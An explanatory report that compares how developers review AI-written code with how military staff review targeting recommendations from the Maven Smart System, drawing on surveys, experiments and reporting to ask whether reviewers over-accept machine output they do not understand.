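# AI code assistants and military targeting: do reviewers over-accept machine output they do not understand?

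## What is being compared, and what counts as over-acceptance?

AI code assistants use language models to write computer code for a person to approve. Military decision-support systems analyse data and recommend options, such as targets for an air strike, but a person formally makes the decision. The two have little in common as products, but both require a reviewer, who may be a developer, an analyst, a military lawyer or a commander, to accept or reject a machine's work, often without being able to follow how the machine produced it.

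Software companies let AI write large amounts of code on the understanding that an engineer approves it. Armed forces answer worries about AI in targeting by pointing to the "human in the loop", a person who must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later reprinted. Critics in both fields reply that reviewers tend to approve whatever appears on the screen. If reviewers in both fields share this weakness, evidence about programmers, who are far easier to study, could help predict how officers behave.

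### How AI-written code gets from a prompt to its users

A developer begins with a prompt, which is a description of what the code should do or just the first few characters of a line, and the assistant returns a suggestion. In the older style of tool, which GitHub Copilot popularized from 2021, the suggestion appears in grey text inside the editor, and the developer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Accepted code then goes through tests, which are small programs that run it and compare its results with the expected ones. Next, the developer submits the work as a pull request, a formal proposal to change the shared code. A colleague reads the "diff", a display of the lines added and removed, and approves it or asks for changes. Once approved, the new code can be merged into the shared version, and a release delivers it to users.

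Agents change what the reviewer sees. An agent takes a whole task, edits as many files as it needs, runs the tests, fixes what fails and submits a finished pull request. Many technology companies now attribute most of their software development to agents that engineers oversee, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The developer first sees the code as a large, complete diff with the agent's own summary on top, instead of accepting it line by line. This is roughly the position a reviewing colleague used to be in, except that the colleague could ask the author why a line was there. Often the agent has also written the tests. A passing test is then weaker evidence that the code is correct, because one misunderstanding of the task can produce both faulty code and a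 test that the code passes.

Some developers no longer read the code that AI writes for them. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, describes "vibe coding" as producing large quantities of complex AI-generated code, often with the intention that no human will read it. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term, described the habit in a passage that Gazi University's *Vibe Coding in Defense Software* quotes: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." More often, developers do intend to check the code. *Human-Machine Teaming in AI-Assisted Software Engineering* (2025) points out that assistants did not understand the broader system and could not signal that a confident suggestion was subtly wrong, so developers had the whole burden of judging the suggestions. Current agents read and run the surrounding code, so the first criticism is now more dated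 than the second.

### How a detection becomes a strike

In targeting, soldiers call the corresponding sequence the "kill chain". Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* defines it as the bureaucratic framework that organises the steps between detecting something and destroying it. The best-documented AI system in that chain is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Its main contractor is Palantir, a data-analysis company. The software began by picking out objects of interest and went on to track targets and recommend available weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026).

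The chain starts with sensor data. In the war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other material, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Middle East command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since risen significantly. In the detection step, computer-vision models search the imagery, label what they find and draw a yellow box around it on the user's map or video feed. The models also attach a confidence score to each potential detection, according to Vision of Humanity.

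Next, a human analyst identifies the object in the box by confirming or correcting its label, deciding for instance whether a long vehicle is a missile launcher or a lorry. If the object seems worth attacking, the staff nominate it as a candidate target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop Maven, lists the steps that follow: the staff locate the candidates, filter them down to lawful and valid targets, rank them, assign them to firing units and fire. To pass the legal filter, a target must be military, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain. The staff judge that harm using a collateral-damage estimate, a forecast of the deaths and destruction that a given weapon would cause around the target.

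Before approval, Maven proposes ways to carry out the strike. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user picks one. An officer then authorises the attack or forwards the package to someone more senior. After the strike, the same interface shows the result through the sensor feeds, and analysts assess the damage.

AI searches for targets, does the first labelling and matches weapons to targets, while people validate, nominate, apply the law and approve. Language models have blurred this division since 2024. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. Anthropic's Claude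 did most of this work in Maven. xAI's Grok also contributed, according to a Pentagon official's sworn declaration quoted by Just Security. Some intelligence products no longer pass through a human analyst. Tom's Hardware reported that Frank Whitworth, who led the same agency, announced that by June 2026 Maven would be sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no one involved in preparing or distributing it.

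Real target packages are secret. The fullest public description of what an approver sees is an illustrative case by Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo. In their case, the software gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral-damage estimate. When the target starts to move, the analyst asks for new options, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing it against using a weapon with a larger blast. Everything they weigh has already passed through the software, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry mainly that the system has framed the decision before any human takes part in it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this worry with a story set in an invented war, in which an analyst has three minutes to check a man's risk score, reads only some of the evidence and confirms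 the score. The story shows where a check could fail but, because it is fiction, gives no evidence of how often that happens.

Set next to each other, the two sequences line up roughly like this:

| Stage | Code | Targeting with Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | The prompt and the existing code | Imagery, radar, intercepted communications |
| Machine proposal | A few lines, or an agent's complete change | Labelled detections, then ranked strike options |
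| First human decision | The developer accepts, edits or rejects | An analyst validates the label; staff nominate the target |
| Further checks | Tests and a colleague's review | Legal review and collateral-damage estimate |
| Final approval | Merge | An officer authorises the strike |
| Effect | Release to users | Strike |
| Follow-up | Monitoring, bug reports and fixes | Damage assessment |

### How fast, and with how many people

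The most repeated staffing figure comes from Probasco. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff and the Maven cell had about 20. The hundred-to-one ratio needs some caution because it compares a war with exercises in which units fire at practice targets. Army leaders also told Probasco about a goal of making a thousand high-quality decisions in an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people shared that work and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

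The numbers reported from combat since then are larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Maven's capacity is far higher. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

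Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the Middle East command had fallen from weeks to hours. DefenseScoop reports that the interval from sensor to shooter fell from hours to minutes or less. These figures evidently measure different parts of the process, and Stanley does not say where either of his two intervals begins or ends.

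None of these figures measures how carefully reviewers looked. Planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war, in which case 1,000 strikes in a day did not require 1,000 reviews in a day. More important here, the published figures count strikes but not the recommendations reviewers rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate even a simple acceptance rate. There is good evidence that Maven speeds up targeting, but not that it improves accuracy. CSIS asserts that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept, found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

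The number of reviewers is growing. Stanley said Maven had over 50,000 users in May 2026, and Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October. Early in the year, the U.S. Army was preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

### Automation bias and its opposite

The vocabulary for describing reviewers' errors comes from aviation research. As airliners became more computerized in the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists began to study how automation affected pilots' vigilance. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the problem automation bias, which they described as using automated cues as a shortcut that replaces a person's own search for information. In a simulator study they published with two colleagues in 1998, experienced pilots made errors of this kind, and some later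 remembered seeing confirming signs that the simulator had never displayed. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published another experiment, which isolated the effect of the aid itself. Participants performed a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring task, people without it did better than people with it. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

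Those failures correspond to the two kinds of error that the literature still uses. An error of commission means acting on a wrong machine suggestion, as when a developer merges code that contains a security hole, or an officer approves a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a launcher. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a developer doesn't check another part of the program because the assistant gave no warning that a change breaks it, or nobody asks how old the imagery is because the targeting display shows no civilians near a building. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply these terms to modern AI and add that in severe cases users trust the system over contradictory evidence in front of them.

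People can also err by rejecting machine advice that is as good as the alternative or better, which is called algorithm aversion. The term dates from 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. Algorithm aversion may also occur in targeting. Kahn and colleagues use the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as a case in which bias against the automation caused harm. An experimental study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel found aversion where many had expected automation bias (abstract in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has warned that legal and ethical scholars often assume people defer to targeting recommendations, when the question calls for empirical work.

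Calibrated reliance, which lies between the two failures, means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. No reviewer achieves this perfectly, but it is the standard for judging both failures.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Over-acceptance means approving machine suggestions more often than their correctness warrants, including wrong ones that a competent check would have rejected. Automation bias is one possible cause of this result, and pressure from managers is another. Thomas describes managers who press employees to meet quotas for AI-generated code. A developer who merges a doubtful change to meet a quota may not be overestimating the machine.

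The result is also harder to observe than it seems. Suppose four imaginary reviewers each receive the same 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The detection rate in the last column is the share of wrong suggestions that each reviewer catches.

| Reviewer | Right ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Acceptance rate | Detection rate |
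|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 90% | 80% |
| Careless | 82 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 20% |
| Approves everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Distrustful | 45 | 45 | 1 | 9 | 46% | 90% |

The careful reviewer catches eight errors in ten and the careless reviewer catches two, though both have the same acceptance rate, which equals the machine's true accuracy. The careless reviewer is hardly better than someone who rejects every tenth suggestion unread, who would catch one error in ten on average. The distrustful reviewer has the best detection rate of the four but rejects half of the correct suggestions, which is algorithm aversion.

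The arithmetic behind this is short. Let p be the share of suggestions that are right, h the share of right ones that the reviewer accepts, and d the detection rate. The acceptance rate a is then

a = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − d)

Knowing a and p leaves one equation with two unknowns, h and d, so many combinations fit. The only firm inference is that if a is larger than p, at least a − p of all the suggestions must be wrong ones that the reviewer accepted. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, puts the baseline accuracy of such military systems at 30 to 60% in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. At 60%, a reviewer who accepted 95 of 100 outputs must have accepted at least 35 wrong ones. This example doesn't establish what happens in real work. For Maven, Khlaaf relies on an investigation from about 2024, as she explained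 in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), while CSIS reports dramatic improvement since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. There are also several steps between a wrong label on a detection and a wrong target.

Even p and d together are not quite enough to establish over-acceptance, because the definition also depends on what a "competent check" would find. The careful reviewer may have missed two errors that no competent person could have found with the time and evidence available. If so, those errors still do harm, but they were not accepted because the reviewer trusted the machine too much, and the remedy is a better machine or more time.

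In both fields, frequent acceptance can mean that the output is good or that reviewers trust it too much. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, raised this problem about a GitHub study in which the merge rate for pull requests rose by 15% with an AI assistant. The code might have been better, or people might have been merging larger changes faster because they trusted the AI too much. In Manson's account in GZERO Media, an Army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of Maven ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. This may well be over-acceptance, but a targeter who had checked the first few hundred detections and found them sound would click in the same way. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how many of the accepted targets were wrong, and how many of those errors a proper check would have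 exposed.

### Who has compared the two fields

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of how well the two kinds of review catch errors, but several writers have covered part of it. *Human-Machine Teaming in AI-Assisted Software Engineering* applies the idea of automation bias, from older research on people and machines, to programmers. Kahn and colleagues connect civilian and military experience through case studies of Tesla drivers, airline cockpits and missile-defence crews, but none of their cases involves code assistants.

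An essay in Military Times (2026) comes closer, since it starts from a software failure. It describes a medical machine that produced so many meaningless error messages that operators restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day. Confirming became meaningless, and one patient received repeated overdoses. The essay warns that defence systems with a human in the loop are repeating the mistake. Other critics of military AI draw different comparisons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, begins with nuclear command and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false missile warning in 1983. Khlaaf, speaking to PBS, used everyday language models mainly as a contrast, because nobody dies when one gets an email wrong. Much of the wider argument concerns particular events, such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, or Israel's use of the Lavender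 system in Gaza, and does not discuss other professions.

Writing that covers both code assistants and the armed forces is usually about military software. Work at Gazi University covers vibe coding as a way to build defence programs. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an airman without coding experience tried to make a useful military application through prompts alone, while a researcher tracked how his view of the AI changed. Neither project examines whether officers who approve targets behave like developers who approve code. However, the two kinds of review may already be connected in Maven. CSIS considers it possible that AI agents write some of the system's own code, though neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. If they do, an officer's judgement of a target depends partly on how well a developer reviewed that code.

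## How much AI-written code is accepted without being understood?

In 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, up from more than a quarter in late 2024. At Stripe, a payments company, agents produce over 1,300 merged pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, gives both companies' figures. People accept a great deal of AI-written code, but an approval doesn't record whether the approver understood it.

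Three kinds of evidence help answer this question, and writers often confuse them: what developers say about their habits, what they do with suggestions while researchers record them, and what they can explain about the code afterwards. These can give different results. A developer may say in a survey that AI code is untrustworthy and merge it anyway, and one who rejects most suggestions may still struggle to explain the ones they kept. Developers who can explain what code does may still miss its faults, so fault detection needs separate evidence.

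### What developers say

The most quoted numbers come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025 Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI at work in the past year, most of them software engineers. Its headline finding was that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, a trade-press article, shortened this to "fewer than half say they review it before committing". Dropping the word "always" makes the claim much stronger than the survey supports.

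Of the respondents, 48% completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 27% somewhat agreed, and 14% disagreed. A developer who checks nearly every time and answers honestly would probably choose "somewhat agree". The 96% is everyone who did not completely agree with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". Answers of "somewhat agree" therefore counted as distrust in one question and as a failure to check in the other, which accounts for some of the gap between the 96% and the 48%.

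Other answers in the same survey suggest that developers do look at AI output. Nearly all (95%) put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting it, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial. Reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code for 38% of respondents and less for 27%. Most (61%) agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. However, Sonar did not define "check", so one respondent may have meant reading every line and another running the program once.

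Sonar also has a commercial interest in finding that developers verify too little. Its press release calls it "the leader in code review and verification", and it has used the survey to advertise that customers of its checking tool are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code. This is no reason to think the answers are false, and Sonar published the survey's wording, which lets readers see that the headline overstates the answers.

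The other popular figure is weaker. Hicklen (2025), in *Blind Trust in AI*, reports that 59% of 800 software professionals use AI-generated code they do not fully understand. The survey was run by Clutch, a directory of software agencies for hire, where Hicklen manages content marketing. Hicklen doesn't give the survey question or explain how Clutch found its respondents. Full understanding is also a strict standard, since most programs rely on libraries that nobody on the team has read. Developers were pasting in code they hadn't checked long before they had AI assistants. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, cite a finding that 15.4% of Android apps contained snippets copied from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and that 97.9% of these had vulnerabilities. Without a comparable figure for code from other sources, the 59%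 can't show that AI has made developers more likely to use code they don't fully understand.

### What they do with the suggestions

People can misjudge how AI affects their own work. In early 2025, the research group METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

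*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers in its trial accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Most said they had made major changes to clean up its code, and in the screen recordings they spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They had an average of five years and 1,500 commits on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, and they knew what good code looked like there.

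That is the strongest evidence against a general habit of accepting AI code without checking it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites further evidence from Sabouri and colleagues, who found that developers ultimately kept 52% of AI suggestions.

The share of finished work that came from the AI could be well above METR's 44% acceptance rate, because a developer who rejects three attempts and keeps the fourth has an acceptance rate of 25% but still ends up with AI-written code. Nobody scored each suggestion as right or wrong, so the low rate could reflect good judgement or algorithm aversion. Few developers know their code as well as those in the METR study. Someone new to a project, or reviewing an agent's change to a part of it they have never opened, has much less to compare the suggestion with.

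### What they can explain afterwards

Two experiments have tested understanding directly, by questioning people about code soon after they produced it. *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2026) reports on 69 participants in Italy, Spain and Switzerland: 34 bachelor's students, 13 master's students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one without AI. In one task they built something from scratch, such as a gift-idea manager, and in the other they changed existing code, for example by adding scores and new rules to a Snake game. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one allowed AI, so that tiredness or a harder task would not count against one condition.

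After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about the participant's code. Some were about where in the code something happened, and others were about why the participant had chosen an approach or what changing it would do. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless and graded the answers to the rest by hand. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but not use AI or search the web.

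Participants got far more done with AI, with a median completeness score of 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. Their median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87.5%. The paper's abstract reports this 12.5-point drop, but the estimated loss is about 6 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11) in a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks. The smaller number is probably the fairer summary, although many participants scored 100% without AI, so harder questions might have shown a larger difference.

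The effect of AI varied a lot between groups and tasks. Bachelor's students hardly differed, with 82% correct when they used AI and 85% when they didn't. Master's students got 62% correct with AI and 75% without it. The drop was largest on the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests for a program that manages films. There the average fell from 93% without AI to 55% with it, while the median for completeness rose from 42.5 to 100. Only a dozen students worked on that task, about half of them with AI, so the exact size of the drop means little. The combination is still uncomfortable, because reviewers rely on tests to catch mistakes elsewhere.

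The experiment provides little evidence about professionals, who matter most for this report's question. When Martin-Lopez and colleagues left out the students, the estimated effect stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. The data from the remaining 22 people are compatible with both a large loss of understanding and none. Participants using AI also switched between files more often while answering, an average of 87 times compared with 34 for the others. They may have had to look things up in code they didn't know well, but their programs were also usually longer. Adjusting for length reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

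Most answers were correct in both conditions, which suggests that people who code with AI understand at least some of what they have made. The questions asked what the code did and why, but none asked participants to find a mistake in it.

The second experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), comes closer to that. Shen and Tamkin worked at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two small tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write code that retrieves records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution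 on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, slightly less than the summary's 17. Either way, the difference is sizeable and statistically significant. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

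Debugging, the ability to find an error in code and work out its cause, suffered most, and code reading suffered least. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive, but their explanation is plausible: the people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own, while both groups had plenty of code to read. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for human review, because a developer might follow an AI's code line by line and feel that they understand it, but have lost some of the practice that helps people notice errors.

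How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 members of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
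| Had it write everything from the start | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the result | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people in the last row let the AI write their code, as the full delegators did, but then spent a few minutes asking how it worked. There were only two of them, so the 86% is mostly anecdotal. Participants also chose how they worked, and those who kept asking the AI to fix things may simply have found Trio harder.

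The study measured learning with a quiz on a new library, which is weaker evidence about an engineer who has used the same tools for a decade. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding. All participants were told to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged delegation, but many workplaces encourage it too.

### Which faults get through

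An experiment by Perry and colleagues was for years the standard citation on faults in AI-assisted code. The researchers gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting a message or opening files only from a permitted folder. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not. Those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

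Automation bias in programming would look like this combination of worse code and greater confidence. However, 85% of the participants were students and most were under 25, so they were not typical reviewers. Other experiments from the same period were less alarming. One with 58 students found that Codex raised the rate of critical security bugs by 10% at most. Another with 25 people found that Copilot improved security on harder problems and made no significant difference on simpler ones.

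A newer experiment with professionals weakens the claim about confidence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 freelance developers and gave each two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one with no AI. The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the second was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told all participants that they would assess security as well as function, and two researchers then inspected the code by hand.

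No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the first task, nobody's code checked that the server's name matched its certificate, which lets an attacker impersonate the server. Few developers recognised that their work was insecure. Eight disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely after the tasks without AI, and three did after the tasks with Copilot. The difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

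Whether these cases are over-acceptance depends on whose check counts as competent. A security specialist would have caught the missing verification, since the researchers did. The ordinary professional developers in the study also missed it in code they wrote themselves, so trust in the machine can't be the only reason they missed it in Copilot's. Copilot did help more developers produce working code on the Gmail task, 20 of 22 compared with 10 of 22 without it. Programs that don't run won't reach users, so the assistant also doubled the number of insecure programs that could have been released.

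One participant asked Copilot for a security review, received sound advice about storing credentials safely, and finished the task without following it. Only one other participant deliberately raised security in a prompt.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes something similar in 14 recorded coding sessions. Only two participants caught security problems that the task description had not mentioned. One immediately saw that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the incoming request, which anyone can forge, instead of from the secure login session. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it named one that the participant admitted not having thought of. The remaining twelve either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had security flaws. The figure of two in fourteen counts people instead of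 faults, and includes a participant who relied on the AI to find the problem, so it should not be read as a detection rate.

Having seen bad suggestions before doesn't seem to be enough for programmers to recognise new ones. In a survey for *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a study of tools that predict a programmer's next edit, 81.1% of respondents had seen insecure suggestions from these tools. Their ability to identify such suggestions varied widely, and neither years of experience nor a background in security reliably made them better at it.

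### What a proper test of detection would need

To measure how often reviewers catch faults in AI-written code, researchers have to plant known faults, ask people to review the code, and count how many faults the reviewers find. Ideally, a second group would review the same code believing that a person had written it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all of this and published a clear detection rate.

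The closest study is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four short pieces of code. Three of the pieces contained a total of eight planted bugs. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether to label the author as having used AI, and whether to label the author as junior or senior.

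The AI label made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, although they rated the same code lower when it was attributed to a junior colleague. They were right to ignore the AI label, since it contained no information about the code's quality. Some earlier results differed. In a study from before language models, engineers rejected patches more often when a label attributed them to a machine. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated colleagues who used AI as 9% less competent, an effect that came from the reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, nearly 98% of the participants used AI to write code. Algorithm aversion in code review may come largely from unfamiliarity with AI tools, in which case it offers little protection once everybody uses them.

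Butler and colleagues counted the engineers' comments but did not report how many of the eight bugs those comments identified. They made commenting optional at first, but some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. A reviewer who left no comment may still have noticed the bug and just given the code a low rating. The code with planted bugs came from earlier studies of code review, and AI had written only the fourth piece, which had none. The experiment therefore shows much more about how people react to being told about AI than about how well they find AI's mistakes.

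*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems than without the reviews, but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to whatever the model had noticed.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports better results for experienced reviewers. Programmers fixed bugs with or without GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, and software that proves programs correct determined whether each fix worked, which is a far stricter standard than passing a few tests. The experts could often tell when the model was making things up and ignored it, but novices were at serious risk of following it and failing. The sample was small, but the result fits METR's study of open-source developers, who also knew their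 code well and rejected much of the AI's work. Some people can evidently review AI code well, but it is unclear how many of those now approving it know the code and have learned to look for the kind of fault it contains.

### Whether better models have changed the picture

Nearly all of this evidence comes from outdated models. Perry and colleagues used Codex, while Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did Mousavi and colleagues. In an early test, about 40% of Copilot's suggestions had security flaws, and in a later one, 70% of ChatGPT's answers misused security functions. The researchers chose prompts where security was at stake, so neither figure is a general error rate, even for those models. Neither should be applied to current models, which are much better at programming.

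It is hard to tell how much better newer models are in this respect. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examines 86,726 errors that seven models made in four programming languages, and finds that the kinds of error differ considerably between models. It covers code that would not compile or that crashed, but not code that runs and gives the wrong answer. An agent that runs its own code can now fix many compile errors and crashes before anyone sees them, so the faults that reach a reviewer are increasingly in code that runs but gives the wrong answer. No study cited here has tracked those faults from older models to newer ones.

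A better model makes frequent acceptance more reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of faults that get through. Suppose a team accepts all 100 changes a model writes, and 10 are faulty. If a better model gets only 2 in every 100 wrong, but the team now accepts 1,000 changes, 20 faulty ones get through.

Workplace data suggest that review may not be keeping up with the volume of AI-written code. Faros AI, a company that measures the output of engineering teams, tracks 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Bugs per developer would be expected to rise if each developer ships more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain this way, although agents may also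 be submitting larger pull requests. Figures like these also can't distinguish faults that a careful reviewer would have caught from those that no reviewer could have seen.

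## Do developers look closely only after something breaks?

A developer can check AI-written code by running it instead of reading it. In the simplest case, the developer accepts the suggestion, runs the program and moves on if it seems to work. If an error appears, they read the code around it or, often, hand the error message back to the model, accept the new version and run that. A developer who works this way looks at code in response to failures, so they may never read code that doesn't visibly break.

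In vibe coding as Karpathy described it, even a failure doesn't lead the developer to read the code. *Does 'vibe coding' make everyone a programmer?* (Urbain, 2025) quotes his post of February 2025: "I just see stuff, say stuff, run stuff, and copy paste stuff". Karpathy also described pasting error messages into the chat without comment, which usually fixed the problem. The model gets the error, and the person only sees whether it goes away. Karpathy was talking about throwaway weekend projects, but for some people, running the program may be the only check available. Nikola Banovic, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Urbain that people without programming expertise often lack the tools or knowledge to evaluate what the model gives them.

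It is much less certain how many professionals work like this. No study appears to have followed developers through the whole loop and counted how often an error was their first reason to read the code. The evidence comes from small observational studies and one company's usage logs, and each covers only part of the loop.

### What researchers saw developers do

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded in unusual detail how people check generated code. They gave 28 people at a university, 24 of them students, three small Java projects each: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. GitHub Copilot had written parts of each project from prompts the researchers had worded to produce typical mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and repair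 the faults, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and a plug-in logged what they typed and ran.

Eleven of the 28 participants said they began by reading the code to understand it. Others ran it early, and one typically ran it first. To find a fault, participants mostly added lines that print intermediate values and reran the whole program. They did this about three times as often as they used a debugger, which pauses a program so the developer can step through it.

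An error can prompt a closer look, but so can knowing that an AI wrote the code. Tang and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of their participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 did not realise it. The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. The informed group also searched the code more, used Copilot more and reported a heavier mental workload. They seem to have worked harder because they expected problems. Everyone had been told to check the code, so the study can't show whether people would have looked without being asked.

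With 14 people in each group, the difference only just reached statistical significance. The warning may also have become less effective since then, given that an AI label had no detectable effect on the Microsoft engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment.

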